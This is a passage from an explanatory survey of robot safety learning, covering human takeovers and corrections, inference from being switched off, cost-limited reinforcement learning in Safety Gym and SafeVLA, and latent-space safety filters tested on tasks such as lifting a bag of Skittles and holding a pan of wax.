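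Actions from a takeover always get the positive mark, whatever the network predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well. The rule also lets a person teach behaviour that would score badly on step count. If the network predicts 50 remaining steps before a robot walks round a bed to avoid a sleeper, and still predicts 48 after ten steps, the advantage is 50 − 48 − 10 = −8, and the detour may well be marked as negative. The same detour is marked as positive if an operator takes over and steers it. But an operator who swings the cup over the sleeper to save time also teaches the robot to do that.

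The tasks were making espresso with a commercial machine, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. Training on the robot's own attempts and the takeovers more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. Success rates were above 90 percent on everything except varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

It is hard to say how much the takeovers contributed. For box assembly, each of two training rounds used 600 attempts without takeovers and 360 with them, and the number of boxes per hour doubled, but none of the comparisons removes the takeovers to isolate their effect. Robots that learned to fold T-shirts and shorts without any takeovers still completed 50 percent more per hour. Amin and colleagues expect takeovers to fix large mistakes more than subtle ones, because interrupting a robot is disruptive and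 even experts do it inconsistently.

Nearly everything the robots learned in these experiments was a skill, such as gripping a filter holder or recovering a box that had slipped. The closest thing to a norm was in a test that counted a folded shirt as a success only if its collar was centred and faced up. The robot succeeded 97 percent of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts, with no takeovers. It learned the collar convention from the people who labelled the attempts.

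A successor, *BEE* (2026), drops the assumption that every part of a correction is equally good. It trains a model to predict how a person would correct each proposed action and how consistent the correction would be in each direction of movement. If operators always lower the gripper by the same amount but vary in how far they move it sideways, the policy stays close to their corrections in height and is freer to learn its own sideways position. *BEE* scored 91.2 percent on average, compared with 57.5 and 42.1 percent for two alternatives, and needed the fewest interventions on its real-world tasks.

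Variation between corrections is probably noise in precise assembly, but for norms it may reflect disagreement between operators. If half the operators keep a cup well away from a sleeping person and the others don't bother, this method would loosen the constraint on distance, even though the operators who kept the cup away may have had a good reason.

### Pushes, clips and off switches as choices

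Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the noisily rational model to all these kinds of feedback. A person picks one option from a set, and each option stands for a path the robot could take:

P(choice) = exp(β r(chosen path)) / sum of exp(β r(path)) over all the options

Here r is the reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When the options are two clips, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Other kinds of feedback differ in what the person could have chosen instead.

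| Feedback | Options | Path that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The chosen clip |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path shown |
| Push | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent by the push |
| Switching off | Pressing the switch or leaving the robot on | The movement so far, then standing still; or the whole planned path |

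The options a person could have chosen from determine what the robot can learn from their choice. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot has to cross a room without walking on a rug. A demonstration shows that the rug is bad and that the far side is the goal, since the person could have stopped anywhere. A push shows only that the rug is bad, because every path the push could produce still ends at the goal.

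A robot can use the formula to learn something from being switched off. Suppose standing still is worth 0 and β is 1. If the planned movement is worth 1, a person will switch the robot off 27 percent of the time. If the movement would scald someone and is worth −5, that rises to 99 percent. A person is therefore 3.7 times as likely to press the switch if the movement is harmful, so the robot should avoid similar movements in future as well as stopping this one.

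Leaving the robot on is also a choice, and with these numbers a person is 109 times as likely to make it when the movement is good as when it is bad. The robot can reasonably infer approval from someone who is watching with a hand on the switch, but not from the person asleep in the bed, who never had the option of turning it off. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot usually has to guess which options a person had, and that a wrong guess can lead it to learn the wrong reward.

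### How people behave when they teach

People also respond to what they think the robot has learned, but the formula assumes that they choose with only its path in mind. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) is a preliminary review of 20 earlier studies of people teaching robots. It compares when each robot learned with when it appeared to learn, and includes no new experiment.

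In some of the studies, the robots learned nothing, but scripted movements and gaze made them look responsive. People exaggerated their actions and changed their timing to suit the robots. A household robot that looks attentive could also convince its owner that it has understood a correction when it has learned nothing from it.

An exaggerated push can change the weights too much, because they move in proportion to the change in features. If the person in the earlier example had pushed the cup down by 30 cm to make the point clear, the weight on height would have risen to 0.30. The optimal path would then run 7.5 cm below the tabletop at the third step, and only the planner's collision check would keep the cup from hitting the table.

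A robot's visible behaviour can also improve how people teach it. In one of the reviewed studies, a robot changed position between demonstrations, so it seemed to be learning as it went, although it learned only afterwards. People who taught this robot cared more about giving it varied examples than people who taught one that stayed still, and the robot performed better as a result.

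## Training under a cost limit: the Safety Gym experiments

If a designer can describe a harm beforehand, a program can count it as a cost during training, and the designer can set a limit on the total. This doesn't require a person to be there when the robot goes wrong, as pushing its arm away from a laptop does. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a collection of simulated rooms for testing this approach. Robots earn reward for reaching goals and incur cost for touching vases or entering danger zones. They act only on sensor readings and receive no language.

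### Reward, cost and a limit

The mathematical frame is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function c and a limit d to the ordinary one. (There can be several costs, each with its own limit.) If J_r(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect to collect, and J_c(π) is its expected total cost, the task is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Suppose a robot can cross a room by two routes. The fast one earns a reward of 10 but knocks over four vases, at a cost of 1 each. The slow one earns 7 and touches nothing. The designer sets the cost limit d to 1. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its expected reward is 10p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + 3p, and its expected cost is 4p. The limit requires 4p ≤ 1, so the best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time and earns 7.75 on average.

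A fixed penalty does not reliably produce this behaviour. If the designer subtracts λ for each vase knocked over, the fast route is worth 10 − 4λ and the slow one 7. The robot always takes the fast route if λ is below 0.75, knocking over four vases per trip, and always takes the slow one if λ is above 0.75. At exactly 0.75 the routes are worth the same, so every mixture of them scores equally well. This value of λ is also the expected reward gained for each extra vase the limit allows. For example, raising d from 1 to 2 would allow the fast route half the time and add 0.75 to the expected reward.

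In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem with a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a wide circle but was supposed to stay inside a narrower zone. With a penalty of 1 it incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

The Lagrangian method searches for the right penalty while the robot learns. It repeats three steps.

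1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost.
2. Change the penalty weight to λ_new = max(0, λ + α(J_c − d)), where α sets the size of the change. The weight rises if the cost is over the limit and falls if it is under.
3. Train the policy a little further by ordinary reinforcement learning, with reward minus λ times cost as its score.

The table applies this to the two routes with α = 0.1. For simplicity, the robot switches at once to whichever route scores better. The slow route always scores 7.

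| Round | Weight λ | Score of the fast route | Route taken | Cost | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 10.0 | Fast | 4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 8.8 | Fast | 4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 7.6 | Fast | 4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 6.4 | Slow | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 6.8 | Slow | 0 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 7.2 | Fast | 4 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 6.0 | Slow | 0 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 6.4 | Slow | 0 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 6.8 | Slow | 0 | 0.7 |

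From round 6, the pattern repeats every four rounds, with one fast trip per cycle, so the average cost settles at exactly 1. But in every round the robot is either three vases over the limit or one under it. Real policies change more gradually, but the weight can still swing. Achiam and colleagues point out that only the final policy from such training is sure to meet the limit.

### Constrained policy optimisation

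Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay close to the limit. Their method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), calculates the penalty weight from scratch at each update.

1. Run the current policy, and estimate from the results how small changes to the network would affect reward and cost.
2. Among changes that keep the new policy close to the old one, find the one that raises reward most while keeping the predicted cost within the limit.
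3. Check the change against the recorded runs, and shrink it until the estimated cost is acceptable.
4. If no small change would bring the cost under the limit, ignore reward and take the step that lowers cost fastest.

Step 2 measures closeness by how much the two policies' action probabilities differ on average, and a number δ caps the difference. Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact version of the update can exceed the limit only by a bounded amount:

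J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 1,400 times ε. In their experiments, CPO kept the cost much closer to the limit than the bound guarantees, almost exactly at it, while the method with a gradually adjusted weight often overshot or undershot.

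### Which methods kept the limit

Ray, Achiam and Amodei repeated the comparison on harder problems in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Safety Gym has three robots, the simple Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo. They have to reach a spot, press the right button or push a box to a target. Danger zones, vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins are in their way, in a new layout for each run. Every time step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the run's cost. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average cost of 25 per run.

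The Safety Gym experiments tested two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, first with no information about cost and then with a Lagrangian penalty. The table averages the results over 18 combinations of robot, task and difficulty, and gives them as percentages of PPO's results without the penalty.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
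| PPO, no limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO, no limit | 109% | 113% | 100% |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

The Lagrangian methods nearly stayed within the cost limit, but they earned 70 to 76 percent less reward than the same algorithms without a limit. CPO earned far more reward than the Lagrangian methods but exceeded the limit in almost every environment. This contradicts the 2017 result, although Achiam worked on both papers. Ray and colleagues attribute the difference to approximation errors, which matter more in these harder environments. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that the earlier experiments used, and they caution that their settings may not show any method at its best.

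The cost limit explains only part of the lost reward. With Doggo, the Lagrangian methods earned 0 and 5 percent of PPO's reward, because they struggled to learn to walk and stay safe at the same time. With Point, TRPO still earned 57 percent of PPO's reward under the limit. Nobody knows how much reward the best policy within the limit would earn in these rooms, so the table doesn't show how much of the loss is due to the limit and how much to the algorithms' failure to learn.

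### What an average allows

A limit on average cost permits regular violations. The robot with two routes knocks over four vases on every fourth trip and still complies with the limit. In Safety Gym, a robot can meet the limit by spending 25 steps of each run in a danger zone, or 100 steps in one run out of four. Few people would accept either if the cost stood for scalding someone.

Setting the cost limit d to zero works only if some useful policy has no risk. The robot in the example has one, since it can always take the slow route and earn 7. But the robot carrying water past a laptop had a 1 percent chance of a spill even when it went round the desk, so with a limit of zero it would have to leave the cup where it was. A zero limit also causes trouble for the Lagrangian method. Cost is never negative, so the penalty weight can rise but never fall, and one early accident makes the robot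 permanently more cautious.

Ray and colleagues mention three other kinds of limit that researchers have tried. One is a chance constraint, which caps how often the total cost may reach some level. If at most 5 percent of trips may break any vases, the robot can take the fast route one time in 20 and earn 7.15 on average. Another is a limit on conditional value at risk, which caps the average cost of the worst outcomes. If the worst tenth of trips may average one vase, the robot can take the fast route one time in 40 and earn about 7.08 on average.

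The third kind limits the expected cost in each state separately, so that a robot cannot make up for harm in one place by being careful in another. If the fast route breaks one vase at each of four points, a limit of half a vase per state rules the route out. But a robot that is skidding towards a vase and can no longer stop has a cost of zero until it hits the vase. To prevent such collisions, the cost or the training method has to account for what will happen next.

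### Who decides what costs

All these methods use costs and a cost limit that people chose. Safety Gym's easier goal task includes one vase, and hitting it incurs no cost. In the harder version, hitting a vase incurs a cost of 1. The vases are the same, but a robot trained only on the easier task has no reason to avoid them. Safety Gym supplies the costs, but its users choose the limit, d, which Ray and colleagues call "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that training does not change.

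The Safety Gym experiments also put every kind of unsafe interaction under one limit, so a step in contact with a gremlin counts the same as a step in a danger zone. If the gremlin represented a toddler, a designer would want a separate, much lower limit for contact with it.

A cost limit is a direct way to give a robot an injunctive norm. A car that copies drivers will speed if most of them do, but a cost for speeding stays the same however many people speed. But somebody has to think of the harm first. Critics of constrained learning argue that it only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues accept that people can get the cost wrong too, and suggest learning it from human data, as constraint inference does from demonstrations. They also conjecture that costs will transfer better than rewards, since a rule against hitting people applies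 whatever a robot is building. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Their stronger argument for a limit is that a designer can state a tolerable amount of harm before training starts, and anyone can later check whether the robot exceeded it. A penalty weight of 0.75 is hard to interpret without knowing the rewards.

### SafeVLA: a limit for a household robot

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied the Lagrangian method to a vision-language-action model. The robot works in simulated homes, where it has to find an object, pick one up, or do both. Language supplies the task, for example which object to find. The costs come from conditions that the researchers defined for five kinds of hazard:

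- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a tight corner
- hitting something the robot saw earlier but no longer has in view
- damaging fragile things next to the object it is handling
- making a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove.

Each violation costs 1. The comparison is with FLaRe, a method that trains the same kind of model for task success alone.

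| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Average cost, FLaRe | Average cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Total cost across the three tasks fell by 84 percent and success rose slightly, whereas reward had collapsed in Safety Gym. One likely reason is that the robot started with a policy that could already do some of the tasks, so it did not have to learn to move and to limit cost at the same time. A version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty did worse than SafeVLA on both measures in every task. When Zhang and colleagues gave the robots impossible tasks, FLaRe's robot kept colliding with things and averaged a cost of 72, compared with 2.2 for SafeVLA.

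The training scenes mattered as much as the costs, because a cost for knocking a knife off a table has no effect on a robot that never encounters a knife in training. When the researchers trained in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, the average cost on the finding task was 5.0, nearly three times as high.

The limit was 20 percent of FLaRe's cost, or about 2.3 for finding an object. Zhang and colleagues chose a relative figure to avoid an arbitrary absolute one. But this makes the norm depend on how another robot behaved. If FLaRe had collided twice as often, twice as many collisions would have been acceptable. An average of eight violations per fetch is also far more than most households would tolerate. The researchers transferred the pick-up policy to a real two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, but they report no success or violation rates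 for it.

*SafeVLA* has drawn the same objection as Safety Gym's average limit. *VLSA* (2025) argues that nothing enforces the limit once a robot trained this way is in use, as a safety filter would. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) changes the training instead. A second network estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state. If it can, the policy trains only on reward. Otherwise, it trains only on getting back to safety.

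Their costs do depend on language. A vision-language model scores each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is, and the researchers weight the answers by hand, giving contact a weight of 5 and an obstacle that is hard to see a weight of 2. In five simulated tasks, ShieldVLA's cost was 21 to 74 percent lower than SafeVLA's, and it succeeded more often in each. The cost never reached zero, and the method has not yet run on a physical robot.

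### Breaking the rule in order to learn it

An agent that learns by trial and error learns to avoid vases by hitting them. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps. Even if their cost had been exactly at the limit throughout training, they would have spent 250,000 of those steps doing something unsafe. Ray and colleagues say that standard methods that don't store and reuse past experience have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would break real vases. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that unsafe exploration has very different consequences for a robot than for a model that writes text.

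In *SafeDojo* (2026), the violations happen inside a world model. The policy proposes 16 courses of action, the world model generates video of each outcome, and two networks estimate success and the probability of touching an obstacle. A Lagrangian penalty then limits the average contact probability over the 16 riskiest steps to 0.2. Averaging over only these steps prevents a long, safe approach from diluting the effect of a brief collision.

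The contact network still learned from collisions, but only ones in an ordinary simulator. For each set of four tasks, the researchers used 750 recordings with a collision and 750 without. The real robot arm contributed only collision-free demonstrations. In simulated tests with obstacles near the target, *SafeDojo*'s rate of collision-free success was 8.25 percentage points higher than the best alternative's. When obstacles were in positions the policy had not trained on, *SafeDojo* did only about as well as the best method that practised without a world model. *SafeDojo* also depends on the accuracy of the imagined video, because a collision that the world model fails to predict adds no cost.

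### Safety gains without anticipation

In many driving simulators, a car heading for a barrier incurs no cost until it hits it. Images show the danger earlier, so a model that understands images might supply a warning. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested this with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. They left CLIP unchanged and added its scores to PPO with a Lagrangian penalty.

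During training, CLIP compares images of the scene with descriptions of good and bad situations, such as a racing car about to crash into a barrier. The score for good descriptions adds a small bonus to the reward at each step. The score for bad ones is averaged over a training round of 20,000 steps, then helps update the penalty weight. The car never receives the images or the text, and the simulator's cost and the limit of 25 don't change.

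The researchers counted a drive as a catastrophe if its cost was more than four times the limit.

| Test | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive, medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive, hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Bullet, reaching a goal | 13.2% | 12.7% |

The safety gain in the paper's subtitle comes from the hard setting, which has the densest traffic and the largest map. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain because two sets of cars trained the same way differed by 8 percentage points. Some of it may come from cars that hardly drove. With CLIP, 29 percent of drives had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5 percent without it.

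"Without anticipation" means that Tetteh and Fleming found no sign that the improvement came from early warnings. For a warning to work, the score must change before the crash, and training must preserve the timing of that change. On a simulated race track, they compared images from up to 40 steps before a contact with images that had no contact coming. The score for bad descriptions was on average lower before a contact, whereas a warning would require it to be higher. The score for good descriptions was also lower. A fall in that score could serve as a kind of warning, so the test does not fully exclude one, but the difference shrank when the researchers allowed for variation between drives. They did not run this test on MetaDrive, where the improvement occurred.

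The method fails the second condition whatever CLIP can detect, because averaging the score over 20,000 steps removes any information about when danger occurred. The averaged score also had almost no effect. On the race track, it tightened the limit of 25 by about 0.001, so the gain more likely came from the bonus to the reward.

In 1,000 test drives on the race track, no car completed even the first of the route's seven stages, and the policies with the lowest costs were mostly those that moved least. A car that stays still can't hit a barrier, so a report that a robot kept its cost limit means little without a figure for how much of its task it completed.

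## Stopping a robot before a failure it has learned to recognise from camera images

A limit on a robot's average penalty still lets it hit some vases. A safety filter checks every action while the robot is in use and replaces any that would make a failure unavoidable.

Engineers have long built such filters with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for finding the states from which a system can still avoid failure. It normally needs equations for how the system moves and a formula for failure, such as the distance between a car and a wall. Such a formula is hard to write for sweets sliding out of a soft bag, but almost anyone can tell from a photograph that they have spilled. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) therefore take the definition of failure from labelled images and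 compute the filter inside a world model.

### From labelled images to a safety value

The latent safety filter, as they call it, takes five steps to build and use.

1. Train a world model on recordings of the robot's camera images and actions. Some of the recordings must show failures, because the filter can prevent only outcomes that the world model can predict.
2. Label each recorded image as a failure or not.
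3. Train a small network, the margin function l(z), on the latent states z of these images. Training pushes l above zero for acceptable images and below zero for failures.
4. Compute a safety value V(z) by reinforcement learning. The robot practises only in futures that the world model simulates, so nothing real gets spilled.
5. When the robot is in use, predict the latent state z′ that the policy's next action would lead to. If V(z′) is above a threshold, carry out the action. Otherwise, take the action that leads to the highest safety value.

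The safety value satisfies

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

where γ is a discount just below 1. V(z) is then close to the lowest margin the robot will ever reach from z if it acts as safely as it can. Later successes cannot make up for a spill, because one unavoidable failure is enough to drag the value down.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a bag of sweets can be in three states: resting, with its sweets sliding towards the opening, or spilled on the table. The robot can leave a resting bag where it is or jerk it up by the closed end, which starts the sweets sliding. Once they are sliding, the sweets will spill whatever the robot does.

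| State | Margin l | Calculation | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag at rest | 1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1, 1} | 1 |
| Sweets sliding | 1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1, −1} | −0.8 |
| Sweets on the table | −1 | 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × min{−1, −1} | −1 |

Sliding sweets do not yet count as a failure, so the margin is as good as when the bag is at rest. A monitor that checked only the margin would allow the jerk, but the filter blocks it because the predicted state has a value of −0.8.

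The discount makes distant failures look less serious. If the sweets slid for k steps before falling out, the value at the start of the slide would be 1 − 2 × 0.9ᵏ, which is above zero when k is seven or more, even though the spill is certain. A threshold above zero lets the filter detect such failures earlier. With the real robot's threshold of 0.3, the filter in this example would recognise a certain spill up to nine steps ahead, or 0.6 seconds at the robot's 15 decisions a second.

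### A car, some blocks and a bag of Skittles

Nakamura and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated car that has to steer around a circular obstacle, a problem with an exact solution to compare against. They picked 250 starting states from which a perfect controller could avoid a collision. The filter, which had only images and the car's heading, prevented a collision from 240 of them. A filter trained on the car's true position did so from 246. When the training data contained no right turns, the image-based filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a crash.

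In the second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, the safety value was already negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip. The margin turned negative only at step 28, when they had fallen. The table compares 50 runs of each method. The policy had trained with a penalty for knocking over red blocks. SQRL is an earlier method that overrides a policy when the estimated risk of a future violation passes a limit.

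| Method | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With the latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter did best, although a red block still fell in one run out of five.

The hardware test used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of the bag being picked up safely and 150 of spills. The filter overrode a person steering the arm remotely when they tried to pull the bag up sharply by its closed end. It slowed them down when they swung the bag from side to side, and did nothing when they lifted it by its open end.

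The researchers also trained a deliberately bad policy. Its demonstrators lifted the bag by the closed end, while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. With unsealed bags, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and in three of those it lost a single Skittle. A policy trained on careful demonstrations lost one Skittle in 15 trials both with and without the filter, so the filter did not make it worse. The samples are small, but the bad policy's improvement is probably not due to chance.

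### What counts as a failure

Half of the 300 pick-up demonstrations ended in a spill. A policy cloned from them would have learned to spill sweets fairly often. A person had marked the spills as failures, so the filter learned from the same recordings what to avoid. Like costs, such labels express an injunctive norm no matter how common the failure is in the data.

The labellers also decide where failure begins. They accepted tilting a red block but counted a single Skittle on the table as a failure. The labels have only two values, so one Skittle counts the same as a whole bag. Labels can also cover acts that damage nothing. If labellers marked every image of a cup above a sleeping person's face as a failure, the filter would keep the cup away even if no water ever fell. But someone would first have to record such images, perhaps with a dummy in the bed.

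Each new rule requires a new safety value. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids retraining for each one by letting the user specify the failure with an example at run time. The filter then treats latent states as failures if their similarity to the example passes a calibrated threshold.

### Facts that do not reach the filter

Labels are of little use if the robot's sensors cannot detect what the labels describe. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with an ordinary camera, but lifted it every time when the robot also had an infrared camera.

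The researchers then trained a world model to reconstruct infrared images from ordinary ones, so that the robot would need the infrared camera only during training. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at widely varying temperatures and often earlier than necessary. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still could not determine how hot the wax was.

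In another test, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. More than five grains on the plate counted as a spill. The camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full. The camera-only model estimated the risk of a spill at below 20 percent in more than half of the cases where the robot was about to spill rice. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake once.

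A stricter threshold can make up for a missing sensor, but the robot then refuses many harmless actions. Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to choose a stricter threshold for each model, aiming to let through about 12 percent of spills. Both models then let through 14 percent. But the camera-only robot had to stop whenever the predicted risk reached 2 percent, so it poured from an empty bottle, which could not spill, in only 18 percent of trials, compared with 60 percent for the robot with the touch sensor.

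The world model's encoder may also discard a fact that is visible in the image. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a simulated ball in a maze with one movable block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. They compared three ways of using the safety labels.

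| What the labels train | Pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Block hazards let through | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on a finished world model | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The world model itself, along with prediction | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate image encoder | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The block was in every image, but the ordinary world model's latent state contained almost no trace of it. The separate encoder did much better because it learned only from the safety labels, so human judgement also shaped what it kept from each image. With this filter, the ball reached as many goals as without it. The result comes from one maze and one world model.

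Mootz and colleagues had set each filter to let through about 2 percent of all hazardous actions, and each one roughly met that target. The first filter did so despite missing 15 percent of the hazards that the block caused, because most hazards involved the walls. A low overall error rate can therefore hide a kind of accident that the filter cannot detect at all, which in a home might be one involving a pet.

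### When the world model is wrong

The Skittles filter also worked with bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of classic and peanut M&Ms. With the classic M&Ms, it began to override the robot's movement before the spill, but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but that the world model's predictions did not match how the new bags moved.

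A wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look safe. In an example from Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, a simulated car drives into a forbidden area missing from the training data, and the world model predicts that it will jump to a safe place. Their filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure. The margin becomes

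min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where u measures the disagreement, ε is the most that the filter tolerates, and κ is a positive scaling factor. If u exceeds ε, the margin is negative even when nothing in the predicted scene looks wrong.

In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, the policy alone failed 41 percent of the time. The original latent filter reduced the failure rate to 30 percent, and UNISafe reduced it to 20 percent. But UNISafe intervened 38 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the original filter, and left 8 percent of attempts unfinished. When Seo and colleagues replayed 50 failed Jenga moves on a real robot arm, UNISafe reduced the number of collapses.

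Networks trained on the same recordings can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested a simulated car on a slippery patch that made it go 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictions of UNISafe's networks hardly differed, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the sensors register a moment later. If recent errors are large, the filter considers a wider range of latent states around the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value among them.

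Cao and Bansal tested their filter on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as theirs. But they acknowledge that their method is reactive. The world model has to make an error before the filter becomes more conservative, so the change comes too late if the first error causes a spill.

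### Learning a task from one video without breaking things

A filter's rules can come from a different source than the robot's task. In *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a wheeled robot with an arm watches one video of a person doing a household task, such as putting a bottle in the fridge. It then tries movements close to the person's until it finds some that work with its own body.

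Before the robot moves, a set of safety critics estimates the chance that each candidate movement will lead to a failure. Each critic is a network trained in simulation to predict one kind of failure. The robot picks the movement with the lowest estimated risk. If every candidate is too risky, it reverses its last movement and tries something else, and after enough failed attempts it changes its grip.

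Across seven tasks, 14.2 percent of the robot's actions were unsafe when it explored without the critics, compared with 0.6 percent when it used them. With the critics, the robot also completed each task in at least two of five attempts. It never completed a task by copying the person's movements directly.

The robot took its task from the video, but the researchers decided what it must not do by listing the kinds of failure in advance: collisions, excessive force, reaching joint limits, losing a grip and dropping things. Dripping on the floor is not on the list, so no critic will stop the robot from doing it, even if the person in the video carefully avoids it. Bahety and colleagues also use a vision-language model to name the steps in the video and check whether the robot has completed them, but the critics use no language.

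### What words add

Failure labels fix a rule before the robot goes into use, but a filter that also takes a sentence as input can let the user choose a rule afterwards. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter in simulation that receives camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". The same scene can have a different safety value depending on the sentence.

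In one task, an arm had to move a block past several objects. The filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76 to 46 percent of runs, but success also fell from 100 to 40 percent. In a separate test, the arm was steered towards either a named object or an unmentioned one. It touched the named object in 26 percent of runs and the unmentioned one in 74 percent, so naming an object affected what the filter blocked. With objects new to the filter, the figures were much closer, at 52 and 60 percent.

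In this experiment, the failure signal still came from the simulator, which measured the distance to each forbidden object during training. The sentence determined which distances counted. Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether vision-language models could provide the failure labels. They gave eleven models a written rule and 500 images, half of which showed a violation. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught only 56.4 percent of the violations. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 85.6 percent but wrongly flagged most of the harmless images. A developer who wants a dependable filter still needs people or a simulator to label the failures.

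Some rules depend on facts that no single image contains. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, give the example of a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth and gets interrupted while rinsing it. The folded cloth looks the same whether or not it still has paint on it. They propose that the robot record that the cloth is restricted, and remove the restriction only when there is evidence that this particular cloth is clean. This is a position paper with thought experiments, and they have not built such a robot.

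They also point out that a filter needs a safe action to switch to, and that stopping is not always safe. In an earlier experiment they cite, a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22 degrees and spilled. When the controller took the movement of the water into account, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by only 5 degrees. The gentler stop has to begin earlier, so a filter that has learned to stop with an empty cup may intervene too late with a full one.

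Words can also express who has the right to make or change a rule. Suppose a homeowner tells the robot to stay out of a room, and a guest later asks it to fetch something from there. A photograph of the robot in that room looks the same whether or not the owner has given permission, so labelling the image a failure could not capture the rule. Tsai and colleagues argue that the guest's request should count as a proposed task and leave the owner's rule in force. Current vision-language-action models generally don't distinguish tasks from safety rules, so the robot would need a separate input for each, and an outside check on who may change the rules.

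## A proposed architecture with built-in drives: LeCun's objective-driven AI

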